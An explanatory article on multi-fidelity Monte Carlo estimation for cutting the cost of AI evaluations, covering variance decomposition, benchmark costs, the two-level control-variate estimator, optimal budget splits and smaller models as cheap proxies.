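# Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo estimation for cheaper evaluation of AI systems

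## Why evaluations are expensive and what a cheap substitute can add

Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo is a statistical method for estimating an average when accurate measurements are expensive but cheaper, rougher ones are available. "Monte Carlo" refers to estimation by random sampling, and "fidelity" to how closely a measurement captures the quantity of interest. The method combines a few accurate measurements with many rough ones to estimate the average of the accurate measurement. Engineers developed it for computer simulations of physical systems, and researchers now apply it to testing AI systems, where accurate measurements can also be expensive.

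An AI evaluation tests a system on a set of inputs, called *items*, such as exam questions, programming tasks or scenarios. Each execution of the system on one item is a *run*. A *grader* (a person, a program or another model) gives each run a score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the main result is the average score.

### What the average estimates

Two things make that average uncertain: the choice of items, and the system's own randomness, since most AI systems can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the items as random draws from a much larger, imaginary population of items. Each score is then

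$$s = x + \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the system's average score on that item over endless repeated runs and $\epsilon$ is the luck of one particular run. The evaluator wants the mean of $x$ over the whole population. *Variance* is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and the variance of the scores splits into a part for the items and a part for the luck:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$$

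Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $\epsilon$ on a given item. The *standard error* of an average over $n$ items, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$, measures how far the average typically is from the true mean.

Suppose a system attempts 200 items once each and succeeds on 60 of them, or 30%. The variance of a pass/fail score is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 24% to 36%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it to 1.6 points takes four times as many runs, or 800. Reducing it to one point takes 2,100.

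Those 800 runs need 800 different items, because running the original 200 items four times each reduces only the part of the variance that comes from luck. In Miller's example, the system's chance of success varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across items, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6. Four runs per item then halve the total variance, whereas four times as many items would quarter it. Even unlimited runs per item would remove only two thirds of the variance in this example. The formula also assumes that items are independent. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

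Real benchmarks often repeat a small set of items. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, three times per model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under the uniform-difficulty assumption, these 198 runs give a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 for 198 separate tasks. If the evaluator cares only about those 66 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, because the system has attempted all of them and the only remaining error comes from random variation between runs. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) defines the target this way, as accuracy over a fixed bank of items.

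### What large evaluations cost

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, and the average run cost less than $2. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Costs vary widely because models differ in price per token (a token is a fragment of a word) and agents differ in how many tokens they use. The table gives prices from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

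| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | one agent, 102 science tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | one agent, 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | one agent, all tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | one agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | one agent, 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

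Each price buys one pass. With eight runs per item, Hugging Face estimates, the leaderboard's $40,000 becomes about $320,000.

Testing a plain model has become expensive too. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that in 2025 Artificial Analysis paid $109 to evaluate GPT-4o and $345 to evaluate o3-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. The company's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists 110 million output tokens for its current test suite at $50 per million, or $5,500 for output alone. The suite has changed since 2025, so part of the increase reflects harder tests. Some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

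The cost of an evaluation has two parts, generating the runs and grading them, and the split varies widely between evaluations. In PaperBench, the split also depends heavily on the choice of grader. By Hugging Face's figures, generating 20 replication attempts costs about $8,000 in model fees. Grading them with o3-mini adds $1,320, or 14% of the total. Grading them with the larger model o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice as much as generating them.

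Grading costs vary widely between benchmarks. A program checks whether a Terminal-Bench task has succeeded, so grading costs almost nothing. Grading is much more expensive for benchmarks like GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs each model on the benchmark's 100 tasks five times, and a language model grades each set of answers against a total of 1,275 criteria, which makes 6,375 judgments per model.

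Human grading is harder to price. Wu and colleagues list verification by doctors or lawyers among the main expenses of evaluation but give no figure. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rerunning the evaluations in its shared repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding human labelling. An expert who needs 30 minutes per run would spend 100 hours grading the 200 runs in the example above.

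A cheap substitute can reduce only the part of the bill that it replaces. On PaperBench, for example, free grading would cut the total bill by 14% if it replaced o3-mini as the grader, and by two thirds if it replaced o1.

### Running less, or running something cheaper

An evaluator who cannot afford 200 runs can do 50 instead. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error doubles to 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval around an observed 30% widens to 17–43%.

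This is tolerable for some purposes, such as ranking models. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that the ranking of models on HELM, a large Stanford test suite, barely changed when they kept a tenth of the examples, although neighbouring models often swapped places even on the full set. Models with very different scores stay in order even when every score is off by a few points. But an error of that size could put an average score on the wrong side of a safety threshold. Hugging Face reports that evaluators can cut static question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 without losing the ranking, but agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

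A more careful way to reduce the number of runs is to stop once the estimate is precise enough. AISI built a tool for this, and in tests on public benchmarks it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The saving comes mainly from skipping planned runs that weren't needed, so an evaluation that was too small to begin with gains little.

The other response is to keep the sample large and make each measurement cheaper. The evaluator can test a smaller model, cut the runs short, or use a quick grader instead of a careful one. The *high-fidelity evaluation* is the expensive measurement whose average the evaluator wants, and the *low-fidelity evaluation* is the cheaper measurement of the same items. A *proxy* is whatever supplies the cheaper scores.

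Suppose a smaller model attempts 5,000 items and succeeds on 41% of them. The standard error is only 0.7 points, but the 41% estimates the smaller model's success rate, not that of the model being evaluated. An estimate's *bias* is the difference between its expected value and the quantity the evaluator wants. Running the smaller model on more items doesn't reduce this bias, and the evaluator can't work out its size from the smaller model's scores alone. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) says that when a cheaper model replaces an expensive one in engineering, the approximation quality of the result is "typically unknown".

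AISI found that evaluations with a fixed compute budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. The bias of a shortened run therefore probably changes between model generations, and a correction worked out on last year's model may not carry over. Changing a model's settings can also introduce bias. For example, lowering the sampling temperature to reduce variance makes answers less random, but it can also shift the average score. In Miller's true/false example, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between 1/3 and 1 across items. The average score is 2/3 at normal temperature and 3/4 at temperature zero, where the model always gives its likelier answer.

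### Using both

Multi-fidelity estimation runs the proxy on a large set of items and the expensive system on a random subset of them, then uses the items scored by both to combine the results. The proxy's scores reduce the noise in the estimate, and the expensive system's scores keep it centred on the quantity we want to measure.

Suppose the 200 items from the first example are among the 5,000 that the smaller model attempted. The smaller model succeeded on 90 of those 200, or 45%, compared with 41% of the full set. The 200 items were therefore probably slightly easier than average, and the larger model's 30% is probably a little too high. The evaluator can lower that estimate by some fraction of the 4-point difference.

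How large a fraction depends on how strongly the two sets of scores move together. Suppose both models succeed on 50 of the shared items, only the larger one on 10, only the smaller one on 40, and neither on the remaining 100. Two unrelated systems with these success rates would share about 27 successes, not 50. The Pearson *correlation*, written ρ, puts this on a scale from −1 to 1. It divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances):

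$$\rho = \frac{0.25 - 0.30 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.2475}} \approx 0.50$$

The smaller model's bias does not shift the combined estimate on average. The adjustment is the difference between the smaller model's average score on the 200 items and its average on all 5,000. If the evaluator chose the subset at random and fixed the fraction beforehand, both averages have the same expected value, so the adjustment averages zero over many repetitions. The combined estimate would therefore still centre on the larger model's success rate, whether the smaller model's rate was 11 points too high or 40.

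A good proxy therefore needs to correlate with the larger model's scores, but it doesn't need to be accurate. A random-number generator that returns "success" 30% of the time would match the larger model's success rate on average but be useless as a proxy, because its outputs are uncorrelated with the larger model's scores.

The method does not improve the expensive measurement. Peherstorfer and colleagues define a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy that the task requires, so the user must decide which model qualifies. If the expensive grader systematically misjudges some answers, the combined estimate centres on that grader's average score, including those errors.

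### Where the method comes from

Multi-fidelity methods adapt an old simulation technique that uses a *control variate*, a quantity that correlates with the quantity of interest and has a known mean. If the control variate's average in a sample is above its known mean, the analyst corrects the sample average of the quantity of interest accordingly. The classical version requires the control variate's exact mean, which nobody has for the output of a complicated simulation. Multi-fidelity methods instead estimate that mean from a large number of cheap evaluations.

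Multilevel Monte Carlo, a close relative, had already done this for equations that engineers solve on a grid of points. It uses coarser grids as its approximations and divides the work between grids using the known rates at which error and computation change as the grid gets coarser. Many useful approximations, such as a curve fitted to earlier results or a model with simplified physics, have no such known rates. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger's *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* (2016) shows how to divide a computing budget among any number of approximations of any type, using only their correlations and the computation each one takes. It also proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased, however poor the approximations are.

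One experiment estimated the average bending of a damaged plate. The accurate simulation took 0.41 seconds per evaluation. Interpolating between stored results took about 0.00002 seconds and had a correlation of 0.999 with the accurate simulation. A third model had a running time between the two and also correlated almost perfectly. Combining all three gave the same accuracy as using the accurate simulation alone, up to 10,000 times faster. The speedup was similar in a second experiment, on a chemical reactor whose accurate simulation took 44 seconds.

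AI evaluations are unlikely to come close to this, partly because of the system's own randomness. The plate simulation always returns the same output for the same input, so a good approximation can track it almost perfectly. An AI system may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In Miller's uniform-difficulty case, items account for only a third of the variance of a single pass/fail score, so two separate runs of the same model correlate at 0.33. A perfect proxy that returned the model's exact chance of success on every item would correlate with a single run at only 0.58. Averaging several expensive runs per item raises that ceiling but costs more.

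## The two-level estimator and the best way to split a budget

In the example of the two models, the evaluator should lower the larger model's 30% by some fraction of the 4-point difference between the smaller model's two averages. In *Multifidelity approaches for optimization under uncertainty*, Ng and Willcox (2014) worked out the best fraction and the best number of cheap runs for engineering simulations. Both depend only on how much each set of scores varies, how strongly the two sets correlate, and what each kind of run costs. Their estimator is called "two-level" because it combines one expensive kind of evaluation with one cheap kind. Later methods add more cheap kinds in the same way.

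### The estimator

The evaluator draws $m$ items at random, runs the proxy on all of them and runs the expensive system on a random $n$ of them. Let $\bar h_n$ be the average expensive score, $\bar\ell_n$ the proxy's average on the same $n$ items, and $\bar\ell_m$ the proxy's average on all $m$. The two-level estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \alpha\,(\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n)$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ is the fraction of the difference to apply. In the example, $n$ is 200, $m$ is 5,000, and the estimate is $0.30 + \alpha\,(0.41 - 0.45)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ignores the smaller model, and setting it to 1 subtracts the full 4 points.

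The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. An average over randomly drawn items has the population mean as its expected value, however many items go into it. If $\mu_{hi}$ and $\mu_{lo}$ are the population means of the expensive and cheap scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mu_{hi} + \alpha\,(\mu_{lo} - \mu_{lo}) = \mu_{hi}$$

The proxy's mean cancels, and so does any bias in the proxy. Pooling the scores does not remove this bias. The average of all 5,200 scores in the example is 40.6%, which is almost entirely an estimate of the smaller model's success rate.

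The proxy doesn't need to use the same scale as the expensive system. If it scores items from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, an $\alpha$ one hundredth as large gives the same estimate. A negative $\alpha$ makes a proxy useful even if it tends to fail where the expensive system succeeds.

The proof assumes that the $n$ items are a random subset. If the evaluator runs the expensive system on only the 200 shortest tasks to save money, its average measures performance on short tasks, and the correction will generally remove only part of the error. The proof also assumes that $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the scores used in the final estimate, a condition that *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. In practice, Ng and Willcox compute $\alpha$ from the same $n$ items, which can introduce a small bias that a separate pilot sample avoids.

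### The best coefficient

Since every fixed $\alpha$ gives an unbiased estimate, the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest variance. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar h_n) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n) + 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar h_n,\ \bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n)$$

Let $\sigma_{hi}$ and $\sigma_{lo}$ be the standard deviations of single expensive and cheap scores, and assume that the items are independent. The first term is then $\sigma_{hi}^2/n$. For the other two, it helps to separate the $n$ shared items from the remaining $m-n$. If $\bar\ell_{rest}$ is the proxy's average on the remaining items, then

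$$\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n = \left(1 - \frac{n}{m}\right)(\bar\ell_{rest} - \bar\ell_n)$$

The two averages on the right come from different items, so their variances add up to $\sigma_{lo}^2/(m-n) + \sigma_{lo}^2/n$. Multiplying this by $(1-n/m)^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n) = \sigma_{lo}^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The covariance comes entirely from $\bar\ell_n$, because the expensive system never ran on the remaining items. Each average covers the same $n$ items, so their covariance is $\rho\sigma_{hi}\sigma_{lo}/n$, and

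$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar h_n,\ \bar\ell_m - \bar\ell_n) = -\rho\,\sigma_{hi}\sigma_{lo}\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Putting the three terms together gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_{hi}^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_{lo}^2 - 2\alpha\rho\,\sigma_{hi}\sigma_{lo}\right)$$

The last bracket is a parabola in $\alpha$. Its derivative, $2\alpha\sigma_{lo}^2 - 2\rho\sigma_{hi}\sigma_{lo}$, is zero at

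$$\alpha = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{hi}}{\sigma_{lo}}$$

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts expensive scores from cheap ones. It doesn't depend on $n$ or $m$. At this value the bracket equals $-\rho^2\sigma_{hi}^2$, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma_{hi}^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{m}\right]$$

The proxy's scores explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the expensive system's scores, and that share averages out over all $m$ items. The remaining $1-\rho^2$ averages out only over the $n$ items that the expensive system attempted.

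For the two models, the correlation of 0.50 gives a best $\alpha$ of about 0.46. The estimate falls from 30% to 28.1%, and its standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.8 points. The evaluator would have needed about 265 expensive runs to reach that precision without the smaller model. The 5,000 cheap runs therefore improved precision as much as 65 additional expensive runs would have, which saves money only if a cheap run costs less than about 1/77 as much as an expensive one.

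### Getting the coefficient wrong

Small errors in $\alpha$ do little harm. If $\alpha$ is off by a fraction $\delta$ of its best value, the correction achieves $1-\delta^2$ of the possible reduction in variance. An error of 20% loses 4% of the reduction, and an error of 50% loses a quarter. But if $\alpha$ is more than twice its best value, or has the wrong sign, the correction increases the variance. In the example, subtracting the full 4 points would give a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 3.2 from ignoring the smaller model.

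Some methods nevertheless fix the coefficient at 1. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) does so when combining a cheap "weak rater" of AI outputs with an expensive "strong rater". It shows that the weak rater is then no help if the average squared difference between the two ratings exceeds the variance of the strong rater's ratings. In the example, the smaller model's scores differ from the larger model's on 50 of the 200 items, so the average squared difference is 0.25, while the variance of the larger model's scores is only 0.21. The smaller model's scores are therefore no help with a coefficient of 1, but they are useful with a coefficient of 0.46.

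*AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, uses the estimated correlation as the coefficient, which is best only if both sets of scores have the same standard deviation. For pass/fail scores with similar success rates, the difference is small (0.50 against 0.46 for the two models).

A coefficient estimated from very few shared items can be far off. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a robot arm by trial and error with only four real attempts per update and used a simulator as the proxy. They warn that a badly estimated coefficient can make the result noisier than an estimate from the real attempts alone, so their algorithm monitors the uncertainty and sets the coefficient to zero when the evidence is too weak.

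Their work also shows why $\rho$ must be the correlation between the scores that enter the average. In a grasping task, the real and simulated robots often did the same things at different moments, so their step-by-step scores correlated at only about 0.17, whereas their totals for whole attempts correlated at about 0.6. Thresholds can cause a similar discrepancy, because two graders whose marks rise and fall together may still disagree about many answers near the pass mark. An evaluator who wants a pass rate therefore needs the correlation between passes and fails, not between the underlying marks. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, note that for engineering models this correlation depends on how consistently the low- and high-fidelity models put the same input on the same side of the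 threshold.

### Splitting the budget

The next decision is how many runs of each kind to buy. Suppose an expensive run costs $c$ and a cheap run costs $wc$, so that $w$ is the *cost ratio*. A budget $B$ must cover both:

$$c\,(n + wm) = B$$

Spending everything on expensive runs would buy $B/c$ of them and give a variance of $\sigma_{hi}^2\,c/B$. To compare the two designs, let $r = m/n$ be the number of cheap runs per expensive run. The budget then buys $n = B/(c(1+wr))$ expensive runs, and the variance of the two-level estimate is

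$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_{hi}^2\,c}{B}\,(1+wr)\left(1-\rho^2+\frac{\rho^2}{r}\right)$$

The fraction in front is the variance of the expensive-only estimate. Everything after it is the *variance ratio* $R$, which is below 1 when the proxy helps. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$R = (1-\rho^2) + w\rho^2 + wr(1-\rho^2) + \frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $r$. One grows with $r$ and the other shrinks, but their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

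$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}$$

and the variance ratio is then

$$R = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{w}\right)^2$$

If the correlation is negative, $\rho$ stands for its absolute value in both formulas. If the best $m/n$ is 1 or less, the evaluator should drop the proxy.

Because of the square root of $w$, if the proxy becomes four times cheaper, the evaluator should run it only twice as often. For each expensive run, the evaluator then makes twice as many proxy runs but spends half as much on them.

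At the best split, each kind of run's share of the budget equals its share of the remaining variance, so an evaluator can check a split by comparing the two shares. If the $(1-\rho^2)/n$ term makes up 90% of the variance but expensive runs take only 70% of the budget, the evaluator should buy more expensive runs and fewer cheap ones.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar rule for AI graders calibrated against trusted labels. Under this rule, about 17% of the answers in the paper's own experiment would have received trusted labels, but only 5% did. That was still enough to rank the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. This is another case where ranking systems requires much less precision than estimating an average.

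Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same square root in a different way. The simplest version of their method sends each item to the strong rater with a fixed probability, and they calculate the best value for that probability. This value matches the $n/m$ above if the weak rater's scores are already the best straight-line predictions of the strong rater's, because the best $\alpha$ is then 1.

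### A $400 evaluation

Suppose an expensive run costs \$2 and a cheap run costs \$0.10, a cost ratio of 0.05, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. The evaluator has \$400, enough for 200 expensive runs if none of it goes to cheap runs. If the system succeeds on 30% of items, those 200 runs give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points.

The best number of cheap runs per expensive run is

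$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{0.8}{0.6}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 5.96$$

Each expensive run therefore comes with about \$0.60 of cheap runs, for a total of \$2.60. The budget buys 154 expensive runs for \$308 and 919 cheap ones for \$91.90. The 919 include the 154 shared items, since the proxy has to score those too. The variance ratio is

$$R = \left(0.6 + 0.8\sqrt{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 0.61$$

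The standard error is $\sqrt{0.61}$ times the original 3.2 points, or about 2.5. The variance formula gives the same result directly:

$$\sqrt{0.21\left[\frac{0.36}{154} + \frac{0.64}{919}\right]} \approx 0.025$$

A 95% interval around an estimate of 30% narrows from 24–36% to 25–35%. Reaching this precision with expensive runs alone would take about 330 runs and cost \$660. The evaluator could instead keep the original standard error of 3.2 points and spend about \$243 rather than \$400.

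That is a useful saving, but the interval is still 10 points wide. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a variance ratio of 0.61 reduces it by only 22%. Halving the standard error would require a ratio of 0.25.

The evaluator doesn't need to hit the ideal split exactly, as the table shows for the same \$400.

| Expensive runs | Cheap runs | Cheap runs per expensive run | Variance ratio |
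|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 520 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 154 | 919 | 6 | 0.61 |
| 125 | 1,500 | 12 | 0.66 |
| 76 | 2,476 | 33 | 1.00 |

Halving or doubling the ideal ratio of cheap to expensive runs increases the estimator's variance only slightly. But at 33 cheap runs per expensive run, the benefit of using the proxy disappears entirely, because so little money remains for the expensive runs, which reduce the part of the variance that the proxy can't predict. Rounding the numbers of runs matters even less than halving or doubling the ratio. Peherstorfer and colleagues recommend rounding both numbers down to stay within budget.

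The number of available items can also limit the split. The ideal split needs 919 different items, and many benchmarks are smaller than that. With only 500 items, the evaluator would run the proxy on all of them for \$50 and spend the other \$350 on 175 expensive runs, for a variance ratio of 0.67. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, like Terminal-Bench 4.0, the budget would be enough to run the expensive system on every task, and a proxy would provide no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

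### When a proxy is worth its price

The table below gives the variance ratio at the best split for a range of correlations and cost ratios. This ratio is also the fraction of the budget needed to match the precision of spending the full budget on expensive runs alone. The fifth column is for a free proxy, and the last shows the highest cost ratio at which a proxy with that correlation breaks even.

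| Correlation | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 | Free proxy | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Once a proxy costs a hundredth as much as the expensive system, making it even cheaper reduces variance only a little. At a correlation of 0.8, making the proxy ten times cheaper lowers the variance ratio from 0.46 to 0.39. Raising the correlation to 0.9 at the original price lowers the ratio from 0.46 to 0.28. An evaluator choosing between two very cheap proxies should usually choose the one with the higher correlation, even if it costs several times as much.

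With a correlation of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 0.1, the variance ratio is above 1, so the evaluator would do better to spend everything on expensive runs. The proxy helps only if $\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{w}$ is less than 1. Moving $\rho\sqrt{w}$ to the right-hand side and squaring gives

$$1-\rho^2 < 1 - 2\rho\sqrt{w} + \rho^2 w$$

which simplifies to

$$\rho^2 > \frac{4w}{(1+w)^2}$$

At a cost ratio of 0.1, a proxy is worth using only if the correlation is above 0.575. At 0.01, the correlation only needs to be above 0.198. As a rule of thumb, the cost ratio should be below a quarter of the squared correlation. This rule is slightly too strict, especially for high correlations.

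Ng and Willcox give a more lenient test, which in this notation is $\rho^2 > w/(1+w)$. At a cost ratio of 0.1, a correlation of 0.31 passes. But the test only ensures that the best $m$ is larger than $n$, not that the proxy reduces the variance enough to make up for the budget spent running it on the shared items. At the same cost ratio, a proxy with a correlation of 0.4 would pass, yet it would raise the variance by 9% compared with an expensive-only evaluation on the same budget. The stricter condition follows from an exact comparison of the two approaches, which Peherstorfer and colleagues published two years later.

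An evaluator who relies on the lenient test risks only a small increase in variance, though. For a cost ratio $w$, the variance ratio at the best split is never higher than $1+w$, so a proxy with a cost ratio of 0.1 can raise the variance by at most 10%. A badly chosen split or coefficient can raise it by more.

Even a perfectly correlated proxy reduces the variance only if it costs less than the high-fidelity evaluation. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the variance ratio approaches $w$, so a perfect proxy at half the price halves the variance.

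### The ceiling

More cheap runs reduce only the $\rho^2/m$ part of the variance. Even with a free proxy and unlimited items, the variance can't fall below $\sigma_{hi}^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. This is the variance that an evaluator would get from

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expensive runs and no proxy. At a correlation of 0.5, each expensive run is therefore worth at most 1.33 runs. The maximum is 2.8 at 0.8, 5.3 at 0.9, and 10 at 0.95. The 154 expensive runs in the \$400 example could never be worth more than 428, and the 919 cheap runs already make them worth 330.

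Adding low-fidelity runs brings quickly diminishing returns. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues, 2018) considers the case where the high-fidelity results already exist and the only choice is how many low-fidelity runs to add. With $r$ low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2(1-1/r)$. Two low-fidelity runs per high-fidelity run give half of the maximum reduction, and ten give nine tenths.

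Suppose the evaluator in the \$400 example has already spent the money on 200 expensive runs and then receives another \$200. Another 100 expensive runs would reduce the variance by a third. Buying 2,000 cheap runs instead, 200 of them on items the expensive system has already attempted, would reduce the variance by 58% and the standard error from 3.2 to 2.1 points. A further \$200 spent on another 2,000 cheap runs would reduce the standard error only to 2.0 points, so that money would be better spent on expensive runs.

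The ceiling explains why engineers have reported such large savings. For the damaged plate, the interpolation's correlation of 0.999 means each accurate simulation can be worth up to 500, and the third model's even higher correlation raises the ceiling further. Gorodetsky and colleagues prove that in the standard multi-fidelity method, the highest single correlation sets the ceiling, no matter how many other low-fidelity models the analyst adds. They also design estimators that avoid this restriction.

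For AI systems, the ceiling is often low because no separate system can predict the luck of a particular run. In Miller's notation, the squared correlation can't exceed $\mathrm{Var}(x)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$, the share of the variance that comes from the items. Each expensive run is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

runs, the total variance divided by the part that comes from luck. In his uniform-difficulty case this is 1.5. Even a free and perfect predictor of difficulty would make 200 runs worth only 300, and a standard error of 3.2 points would fall to 2.6.

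The limit is higher when the system almost always passes some items and almost always fails the rest. If differences between items account for 80% of the variance, each expensive run can be worth up to five. The limit doesn't apply to a cheap grader that scores the same runs as the expensive grader, since a lucky answer raises both grades. Such a grader can correlate almost perfectly with the expensive one, but the evaluator has to run the expensive system to produce every answer the cheap grader scores.

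## Smaller models, shortened runs and simulators as the cheap evaluation

Smaller models, shortened runs and simulators can all supply cheap scores, but these correlate with the expensive scores for different reasons. A smaller model tends to fail on the same items as a larger one. A shortened run is the first part of a run that the evaluator would otherwise have completed. A simulator puts the same robot or driving software in a copy of the same scene.

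### Smaller models

The evaluator runs the smaller model on the same items, with the same prompts, tools and grader. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the broadest evidence on how strongly two models' scores then correlate. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models item by item. On many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores varied about as much as one model's scores did:

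$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) \approx \mathrm{Var}(s_A)$$

If the two models have similar success rates, the left-hand side equals $2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(s_A)$, so the correlation is about 0.5. Even a free proxy with that correlation saves only 25% of the budget.

A smaller model usually succeeds less often than a larger one, and for pass/fail scores this limits the correlation by itself. Suppose the larger model succeeds at a rate $p$ and the smaller one at a lower rate $q$. The correlation is highest if the smaller model succeeds only where the larger one does too. The covariance is then $q - pq$, and the correlation is

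$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)}}$$

If the two models' success rates are 80% and 40%, the correlation between their pass/fail scores can't exceed 0.41. With rates of 10% and 1%, it can't exceed 0.30. In a test for sabotage, if the smaller model never commits any, all its scores are 0, so the correction is also 0, whatever the larger model does.

Correlations can be higher when the score is a number rather than a pass or fail. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities and measured their errors in powers of ten. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 across the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extreme answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

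In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This probably overstates how useful one model would be as a proxy for another, because the errors are signed and both models' errors depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, but neither would show which questions the other found hard.

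A smaller model from the same developer is the natural proxy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between accurate models. Its main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The study of estimation questions found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

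For a proxy, failing on the same items as the target model also matters more than giving the same wrong answers, because two different wrong answers both score 0 and so don't lower a pass/fail correlation. On one clinical-genetics task in *CGBench* (2025), the models' answers agreed little, but all the models failed on the same 74.6% of the items.

A very small model's score can depend partly on the position of the correct answer, as well as on the difficulty of the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in 24 models' correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question.

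A high correlation across models doesn't imply a high correlation across items. *PACE* (2026) selects cheap questions whose average score predicts a model's score on an expensive agent benchmark. Across 14 models, its predictions were off by less than 4 points on average, at less than 1% of the cost. But the evaluator never runs the new model on the agent benchmark, so they can't correct the prediction if the two scores are related differently for that model.

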